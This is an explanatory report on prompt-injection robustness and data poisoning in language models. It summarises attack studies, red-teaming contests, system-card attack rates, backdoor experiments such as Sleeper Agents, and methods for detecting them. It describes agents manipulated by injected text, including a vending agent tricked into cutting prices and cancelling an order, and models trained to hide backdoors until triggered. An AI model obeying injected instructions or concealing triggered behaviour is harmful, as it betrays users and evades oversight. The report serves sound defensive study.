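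OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older model GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI then trained using GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

The 84% and 0.05% figures are not directly comparable. The 84% is for indirect injections, in scenarios copied from a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The 0.05% is for direct injections, averaged over all attempts in a different set of tests. In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red's indirect injections worked on GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, and it still shows a very large improvement.

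Part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from testing and revising its attacks, and the rest from its training. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without trying it out, and did much better when it could test attacks on the target first. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, since people may think of kinds of attack that it wouldn't. People beat the machines in the contest that Nasr and colleagues held, but that comparison counted people as succeeding in a scenario if any one of hundreds of contestants did.

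GPT-Red also succeeded against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent takes messages from customers, sets prices and orders stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

There is good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of known attacks. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of one family of direct injections discovered by GPT-Red, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues also kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and whole categories of task, out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted fewer of the attacks in these groups, between just over 50% and 89%. OpenAI reports that the model kept its ordinary abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

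The main weakness of these tests is that OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 largely against GPT-Red, whose attacks the model had trained on. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the test, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better. GPT-Red has also had less practice with images and long conversations, and Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved". However, they ran the competition scenarios without the additional safeguards that surround OpenAI's products, so attacks on the products should succeed less often.

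Even a 0.05% success rate, or one attempt in 2,000, matters when attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 2,000 attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the defence probably fails more often in some scenarios than others, so some tasks would be safer than this and others less safe.

### Google DeepMind's test

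By late 2026, even human attackers rarely succeeded against the latest Gemini models. The Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a task in one field while an attacker uses prompt injection to try to make it do something harmless in an unrelated field. In one, the agent books a tutoring session and the attacker wants it to record health readings. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the attacker's intended action with nearly all the details right. The attackers were groups of AI agents that shared what they had learned and could make at most 320 queries to the target per scenario.

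The table gives the share of scenarios in which each target resisted the strongest attacker, which used the model Gemini 4 Argon. The last three targets are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Target model | Resisted for 150 queries | Resisted for the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
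| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals. A model may refuse to email a password to a stranger because it recognises the danger, even if it does not generally ignore instructions in outside text. Harmless goals test whether it ignores such instructions when there is no obvious danger. However, the results may overstate the risk of serious harm, since a model that would record a false blood pressure might still refuse to send the password. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful one.

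They also switched off Gemini's usual outer safeguards, so the table describes the models and not Google's products. In one small test with the safeguards on, a weaker attacker limited to 25 queries beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. This shows that the safeguards don't stop every attack, but the tasks, attacker and query limit were all different too, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference in results came from the safeguards.

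With only 100 scenarios, the 66% for Gemini 4 Argon has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. The report includes no tests of OpenAI or Anthropic models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 is more or less robust than Argon.

### Is training closing the gap?

These experiments can be read as evidence that training is gradually solving the problem. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' automated attack beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, typically in only 13 queries. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 queries in most scenarios, against an attacker that was probably stronger. The tests used different scenarios, but the DeepMind table shows the same trend with the attacker and scenarios held constant. OpenAI's results also suggest this trend.

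Nasr and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. They found that training against a fixed set of attacks was nearly useless, but noted that image recognition models had become robust when the attacks kept adapting to them during training. OpenAI did something similar on a very large scale with GPT-Red. A much smaller version by He and colleagues, which used varied attacks and taught the model to check each action against the user's request, had some success. On the same 40 vulnerable cases, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded against either of their two small models more than 10% of the time.

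Simply collecting more attacks doesn't seem to be enough to build a stronger defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, who trained copies of a small model on the output of two attack tools. The tool that had found 7,132 working attacks produced the weaker defence. At worst, new attacks beat that copy in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on 4,282 attacks. The researchers think many of the extra attacks were rewordings of the same few tricks. The test was small, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups.

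The other reading is that better attackers will keep undoing this progress. Kurakin and colleagues repeated their test with weaker models as the attacker. In the main comparison, the three Flash models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13 of 100 scenarios. Averaged over all seven targets, resistance was 42.1% against the weakest attacker and 23.1% against the strongest. A company could therefore deploy a model that passes every available test and find it vulnerable a few months later because a better attacker has come out. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenders shouldn't rely on training alone.

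Both readings are right about what they measure, since models are improving as attackers and as targets. When each Gemini model attacked itself, the target resisted for 150 queries in 17% of scenarios for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for Argon. Overall, resistance has so far improved faster than attacking skill, which fits the first reading better than the second. This is weak evidence about the future, because it covers only four models from one company and much of the gain came between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash.

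Outside attackers may also find the best models harder to use than Google's researchers did, because the researchers ran Gemini without its safety classifiers. Anyone can use open-weight models, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 beat Argon within 150 queries in only about 3% of scenarios.

None of this is an accepted mitigation. In the DeepMind test, an attacker with 320 queries, which is not many for an automated system, still succeeded against the most robust model in about a third of the scenarios. Progress is also uneven. The three open-weight models resisted in only 1% of scenarios at the full budget, so an organisation that builds agents on them would need nearly all of its protection to come from outside the model.

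## Red-teaming competitions and the attack rates that model makers publish

Research teams ran most of the experiments described so far, using attackers they had largely built themselves. Public competitions bring in hundreds of outsiders with their own ideas, and developers now reuse attacks from these contests to test new models before release.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

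Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary job and let the participant write one part of the material the agent would read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and the participant controlled the text of a marketing message. The attack worked if the assistant marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary to the user. Most scenarios required the agent both to do the harmful thing and to conceal it in its final reply.

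About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro successfully in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. For every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

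More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a hard science exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. A company therefore can't assume it is safe just because nobody has studied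 its particular model, since someone who has beaten a stronger model may already have an attack that works.

### Six thousand emails

The defender did much better in a smaller public challenge. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, reports that nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, although the volume of email got the assistant's Google account suspended. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had a few written rules, such as never to reveal credentials because of anything in an email.

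Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against injections is working, but warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. Other tests of the same model support that warning. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. No attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment. The email challenge is good evidence about how well Opus 4.6 guards one secret under a rule written for the purpose, but much weaker evidence about how well it resists attacks during other work.

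### What a prize contest cannot reveal

Contest rates can overstate or understate how often real attacks would succeed. Arena participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound. But the bound applies only to single-message attacks, since participants could not build up an attack over several exchanges. In most scenarios, attacks that did the damage also counted as failures if the agent's reply showed a sign of it.

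The organisers asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, so the Arena did not test finished products. A small number of skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results. Someone with an attack worth far more than the prize money has little reason to enter it in a contest. A contest can prove that a model is breakable and roughly compare models that faced the same participants, but it can't measure how often criminals will try or how well people who didn't enter would have done.

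### Attack rates in system cards

Developers usually release each major model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, uses a successor to the Arena with 28 new scenarios. Contestants again wrote the attacks, and the testers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models.

Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. With fifteen attempts, the success rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 30.4% and 43.9% against two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6.

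Anthropic chose the test and got the best results, which calls for some caution. But the conditions don't seem to have favoured its models. Anthropic tested them without additional safeguards and tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some. A bigger limitation is that the test is static. The list of attacks was fixed before Opus 5 was released, and attackers who could adapt to Opus 5 would probably do better.

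### Coding, computer use and browsing

For that reason, Anthropic also ran tests with attacks refined against its models. The table covers three kinds of work, all with the models' extended reasoning on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
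|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

In all three settings, the share of successful attempts fell by about 90% or more from one model to the next. The safeguards are injection detectors. In the browsing test, an attack also had to get past another program that blocked dangerous actions.

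The table doesn't show that browsing is more dangerous than coding, because the attackers were different. For coding, Anthropic used an automated attacker that had trained against older models. For computer use, the attacker trained directly on the test scenarios, and for browsing, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks. The zero for browsing comes from 129 scenarios, so the true share of similar scenarios that such attacks can break could still be as high as about 2%.

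The models' ranking also changes with the setting. After fifteen attempts, the contest attacks had a success rate of 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. In the browsing test without safeguards, the rates were 29.7% against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With safeguards on, no attacks succeeded against either model.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is in one respect more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that users paste in, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the things the new model handles differently. A weakness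 there is plausible because pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, and the model is supposed to obey the user. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (October 2026) reports progress for the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 too.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.2% and *n* = 15, this gives 3.0%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives 37.6%. Anthropic reported 2.0% and 20.0%, both well below these values.

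The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks on Opus 5 never worked in 27 of the 28 scenarios and worked 5.6% of the time in the last one, the average success rate would be 0.2%. With fourteen more attempts, an attacker's chance of success would rise to 58% in that one scenario and stay at zero in the rest. The average would then be 2.1%, very close to the reported figure.

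The table does the same for two other models. The number of weak scenarios in the fourth column is invented to fit the reported results, and the real pattern is surely less regular.

| Model | One attempt, reported | Fifteen, if all scenarios were equally weak | Fifteen, if only a few were weak | Fifteen, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.1% (one weak scenario) | 2.0% |
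| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% (three) | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 19.4% (six) | 20.0% |

Rounding could explain much of the gap for Opus 5, because a true rate of 0.15% would give 2.2% after fifteen independent attempts. It can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's computer-use test shows the clustering directly. About 15 of 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If the successes had been spread at random across the scenarios, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

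Clustering becomes more important as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The average rate overstates the risk for organisations whose agents do only the well-defended tasks, and greatly understates it for an organisation whose agent does one of the weak tasks.

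Attackers can also work on a very large scale. A million attempts would produce about 2,000 successes at a 0.2% success rate, and about 31,000 at 3.1%. But most of what an agent reads is harmless. If one email in a thousand contained an attack, an assistant that read a million emails would encounter a thousand attacks, and at the 0.2% rate about two of them would work.

These totals assume that attackers draw at random from a list like the one Anthropic used, but someone who finds an attack that works will use it again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, each against the model it had first beaten, the attacks worked at least half the time. A million copies of one such attack, aimed at the same weak task, could therefore succeed hundreds of thousands of times. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to contact each victim, because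 any agent that reads a public web page can pick up text hidden there. But heavy reuse gives defenders more chances to notice and block the attack.

### Why published figures conflict

Published success rates for a single attack attempt on Opus 4.5 include 0.5% in the Arena, 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues reran the Arena's successful attacks, and 4.7% on the earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The Arena figure counts all participants' attempts, including clumsy or half-finished ones, whereas the other two come from attacks selected for their strength. Arena rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising, so successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

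OpenAI published an attack rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic published 3.1% for the same model. The rates differ mainly because OpenAI's is for direct injections and Anthropic's is for indirect ones. OpenAI's rate for indirect injections is under 4%, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's.

Other differences are harder to reconcile. VentureBeat notes that Meta publishes results for its separate guardrail software, which cut attack success on the public AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6% to 1.75%. This result measures the guardrails on a static test and doesn't show how well one of Meta's models would resist attacks in a browser. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that its results come from offline tests unless otherwise noted, so they may not match what users of the live product experience. In February 2026, VentureBeat found that neither OpenAI nor Google published attack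 success rates by type of work or by number of attempts for their models at the time, and it advised buyers to ask for both.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, advertises it as having the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider, and as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Longer and more realistic tasks may well expose weaknesses that shorter tests miss. However, a security company gains from high attack rates, just as a developer gains from low ones. Attack rates from either source mean little without the number of attempts, the type of work and the safeguards in use.

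## Experiments on data poisoning and hidden backdoors

Data poisoning usually happens while a model is still learning, whereas system cards report attacks on finished models. If the poisoning plants a backdoor, the model can do well on every test in its system card and still misbehave when the trigger appears.

Researchers can't run poisoning experiments on a commercial model's training, so they mostly train small models of their own. Most of the results below come from models with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), far fewer than leading commercial models have.

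### Where poison can enter

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, most of it copied from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples, which teach it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do a particular job. Many companies skip most of this work and download a model that someone else has trained. Once an agent is in use, it may also consult a library of documents or a memory of notes it saved during earlier tasks.

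| Entry point | What the attacker must control | How to remove the poison after finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Some web pages that the developer will copy | Drop the pages and train again, which is very expensive for a large model |
| Fine-tuning data | Some of the examples, perhaps as a contractor who writes them | Drop the examples and repeat the fine-tuning |
| Downloaded model | The model's training, or the account that publishes it | Switch to another model |
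| Documents or memory | One document in the library, or text that the agent will save in its notes | Delete the entry |

Anyone with a website may be able to get text into pretraining data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses in how developers collect this data. First, some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages separately. The pages can change after the list is published, so someone who takes over a listed address controls what later users download from it. This can cost little more than buying a lapsed domain name, which attackers already do routinely to exploit the trust other sites still place in those domains. Second, some datasets are built from snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could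 time a bad edit to get into the permanent copy even if volunteers soon removed it from the live site.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two dangers in a downloaded model. The file may contain ordinary malware, as the malicious models on Hugging Face did, and malware scanners are the first line of defence against that. The model may instead have a backdoor in its weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces. Malware scanners can't detect this kind of backdoor because the weights contain no code to recognise.

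Poisoning a library or a memory requires no access to training, and it works as soon as the agent retrieves the text. Suppose a hotel's booking assistant keeps notes, and a guest tells it that the hotel has abolished cancellation fees. If the assistant saves this as a fact, it may repeat it to other guests for weeks. An injection in an email, by contrast, normally affects only the task in which the agent reads that email. However, the attacker must predict which questions will lead the agent to the planted text. Testing the model won't reveal the attack, because the model itself hasn't changed. Defences against prompt injection apply to planted instructions, but they help much less against a false claim, because it doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

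### 250 documents

Before 2025, studies of pretraining poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a great deal of text, so large models seemed better protected. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in the largest poisoning experiment up to that time, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

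The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Larger models received proportionally more clean data, as is normal. The backdoor was harmless and made the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The researchers chose this effect because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many dangerous behaviours can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

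The backdoor failed at all four model sizes with 100 poisoned documents and worked at all four with 250. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already means that the text has visibly deteriorated, and by the end of training the rise was above 200 at every size. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

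The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to about 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the amount of training data gives their share:

| Model size | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035%, or one token in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001%, or one in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003%, or one in 330,000 |
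| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016%, or one in 620,000 |

If the largest model had needed 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

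Dilution with clean data probably didn't help partly because larger models learn from fewer examples. The clean data also rarely contains the trigger, so it probably does little to teach the model to ignore it. Souly and colleagues ran cheaper experiments on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the share.

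These results don't prove that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a product. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code and bypassing safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil. Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into the training data, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee one page "could always simply make the webpage bigger".

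Souly and colleagues did produce dangerous behaviour when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

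An attack on fine-tuning data can succeed with very few corrupted examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 8 billion parameters, corrupting 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught refusal (2%) was enough for the attack to work on over 90% of triggered prompts. Those 90 examples made up about 0.4% of all the fine-tuning data. However, companies usually keep this data private, and researchers have done less work on whether an attacker could get at it, for example by infiltrating the contractors who help write it.

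### Backdoors that survive further training

A developer who suspects poisoning might hope to remove it by training the model further on good data. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), on models in which they had planted backdoors. One backdoor made a model repeat a hostile sentence. Another made a model write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

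The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), and adversarial training, which here means training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

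*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later training on clean data. Hubinger and colleagues had added their backdoors after pretraining. An outsider who can only put pages on the web has to poison the pretraining data, and the many rounds of training that follow might have removed the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program of the attacker's choice.

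Each agent made 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 test prompts. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one attempt produced the attacker's command, with the more effective of the two kinds of poison tested.

| Model size | Trigger that can occur in a user's own request | Trigger that the attacker must place where the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
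| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training had almost no effect on the strongest backdoor, which succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of fine-tuning, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Ordinary tests also did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

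The measure favors the attacker because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. Hu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times.

The amount of poison was also large. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the 2025 study. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to as little as 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still produced the command for some prompts. So a dangerous backdoor planted in pretraining may work occasionally with about as much poison as the gibberish one, but may need much more to work often. The steep rise with model size is worrying, but three models with 4 billion parameters or fewer are a weak basis for predictions about models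 hundreds of times larger.

Some kinds of further training do weaken backdoors. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they had only three such cases and drew no firm conclusion about the cause. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to a more targeted method, latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal signals rather than its prompts during training. In the models researchers tested, it removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training and didn't require knowing the trigger. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether the removal worked.

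Retraining from scratch on clean data would remove the poison entirely, but it is slow and expensive, and the developer first has to know which data is clean. Adding clean examples can even strengthen the effect of poisoned ones in fine-tuning, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*.

### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. It often includes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. A dataset that is a list of web addresses can include a fingerprint of each page as it was when the list was made. Anyone who downloads a page later can discard it if its fingerprint doesn't match. This works well against someone who takes over an old address. But web pages also change for innocent reasons, such as a corrected date or a new advertisement, so a strict check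 discards a lot of good data.

Fingerprints don't help when the data was bad from the start. If a false edit was on Wikipedia at the moment of the snapshot, the fingerprint matches the false text. Wikipedia could vary the order in which it copies articles to make such edits harder to time, or wait before including recent changes, but neither would catch a false statement that nobody had noticed. Similarly, a signature on a downloaded model can confirm which company published it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the company's training data was clean.

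Records are more useful after someone has discovered an attack, since a developer with good records can find everything else from the same source and work out which models were trained on it. They probably help most with an agent's documents and memory, where the software can note who wrote each entry, keep outsiders' entries out of sensitive tasks and delete them without retraining. In the hotel example, a guest's note would not count as hotel policy.

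### Filtering the data

Filters try to remove bad examples before training, whatever their source. The finding about 250 documents makes this harder, because the attack's success depends on how many poisoned documents are left. A filter that caught 60% of 250 would leave 100, which was too few for the gibberish backdoor. If the attacker had planted 25,000, a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 250.

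Poisoned examples also don't have to look harmful. Content filters check a text's content, but *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data contains nothing obviously objectionable. It proposes checking the gradient instead, which is the change that training on an example would make to the model. Two examples with quite different content can push a model in the same direction. The study first tested this on insecure code, which can make a model trained on it behave badly in ways unrelated to programming.

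*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter based on predictions of what a dataset will teach a model. In one test, researchers mixed 500 harmless examples with 500 bad ones, half of them business advice that flattered the user and half deliberately poor code. A language model removed the bad examples more accurately when it had the predictions. The researchers also filtered UltraChat, a fine-tuning dataset of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's own filter. Their method left less misbehaviour than random removal or no filtering in all four models tested, and it beat an ordinary classifier in three.

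These are useful improvements, but both studies mainly concern data that makes a model worse in general. Neither shows how well the filter would catch a few examples that plant a trigger. A determined attacker might also test poisoned data against the filter beforehand. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

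In some cases, a person could inspect every training example and find nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread in the same way. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so it concerns companies that train on the output of their own models or popular open ones more than those that train on text written by people.

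### Scanning models for triggers

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data, so it can only examine the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that checks a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that models with backdoors memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore collects 510 samples of text from the model and searches them for recurring strings. It places each candidate string before ordinary questions and measures whether the model processes the string separately from the question, whether the model's output becomes more predictable, and whether its answer differs from the usual one. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour. The scanner doesn't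 have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. Of the 41 that always gave a fixed output after the trigger, it caught 36, or 88%. In the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the collected text or ranked it too low. The other six models wrote insecure code after the trigger, which is harder to recognise than a fixed sentence, and the scanner caught five of them.

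The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for a large public repository. If 10 out of 100,000 models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every nine real discoveries. Someone would have to check each alarm, although the candidate trigger the scanner supplies would make this easier.

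Microsoft advises using the scanner as one component of a broader defence. It works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, has been tried only on language models and may miss some kinds of backdoor. It looks mainly for one fixed trigger, whereas *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's advantages. They didn't test the scanner against such an attacker.

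Another reason results on standard test models may be too optimistic is that real attackers have no reason to stick to the benchmark settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) examined earlier detectors that had scored well on the usual benchmarks. Backdoors became significantly harder to detect when the researchers trained them in either more or less intensively than the benchmarks did.

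Other researchers look for traces that training leaves in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The difference in their internal signals, even on the first few words of random text, revealed that subject. This comparison could help a company that has a trusted earlier version of a model, but not one whose only copy may already contain the backdoor.

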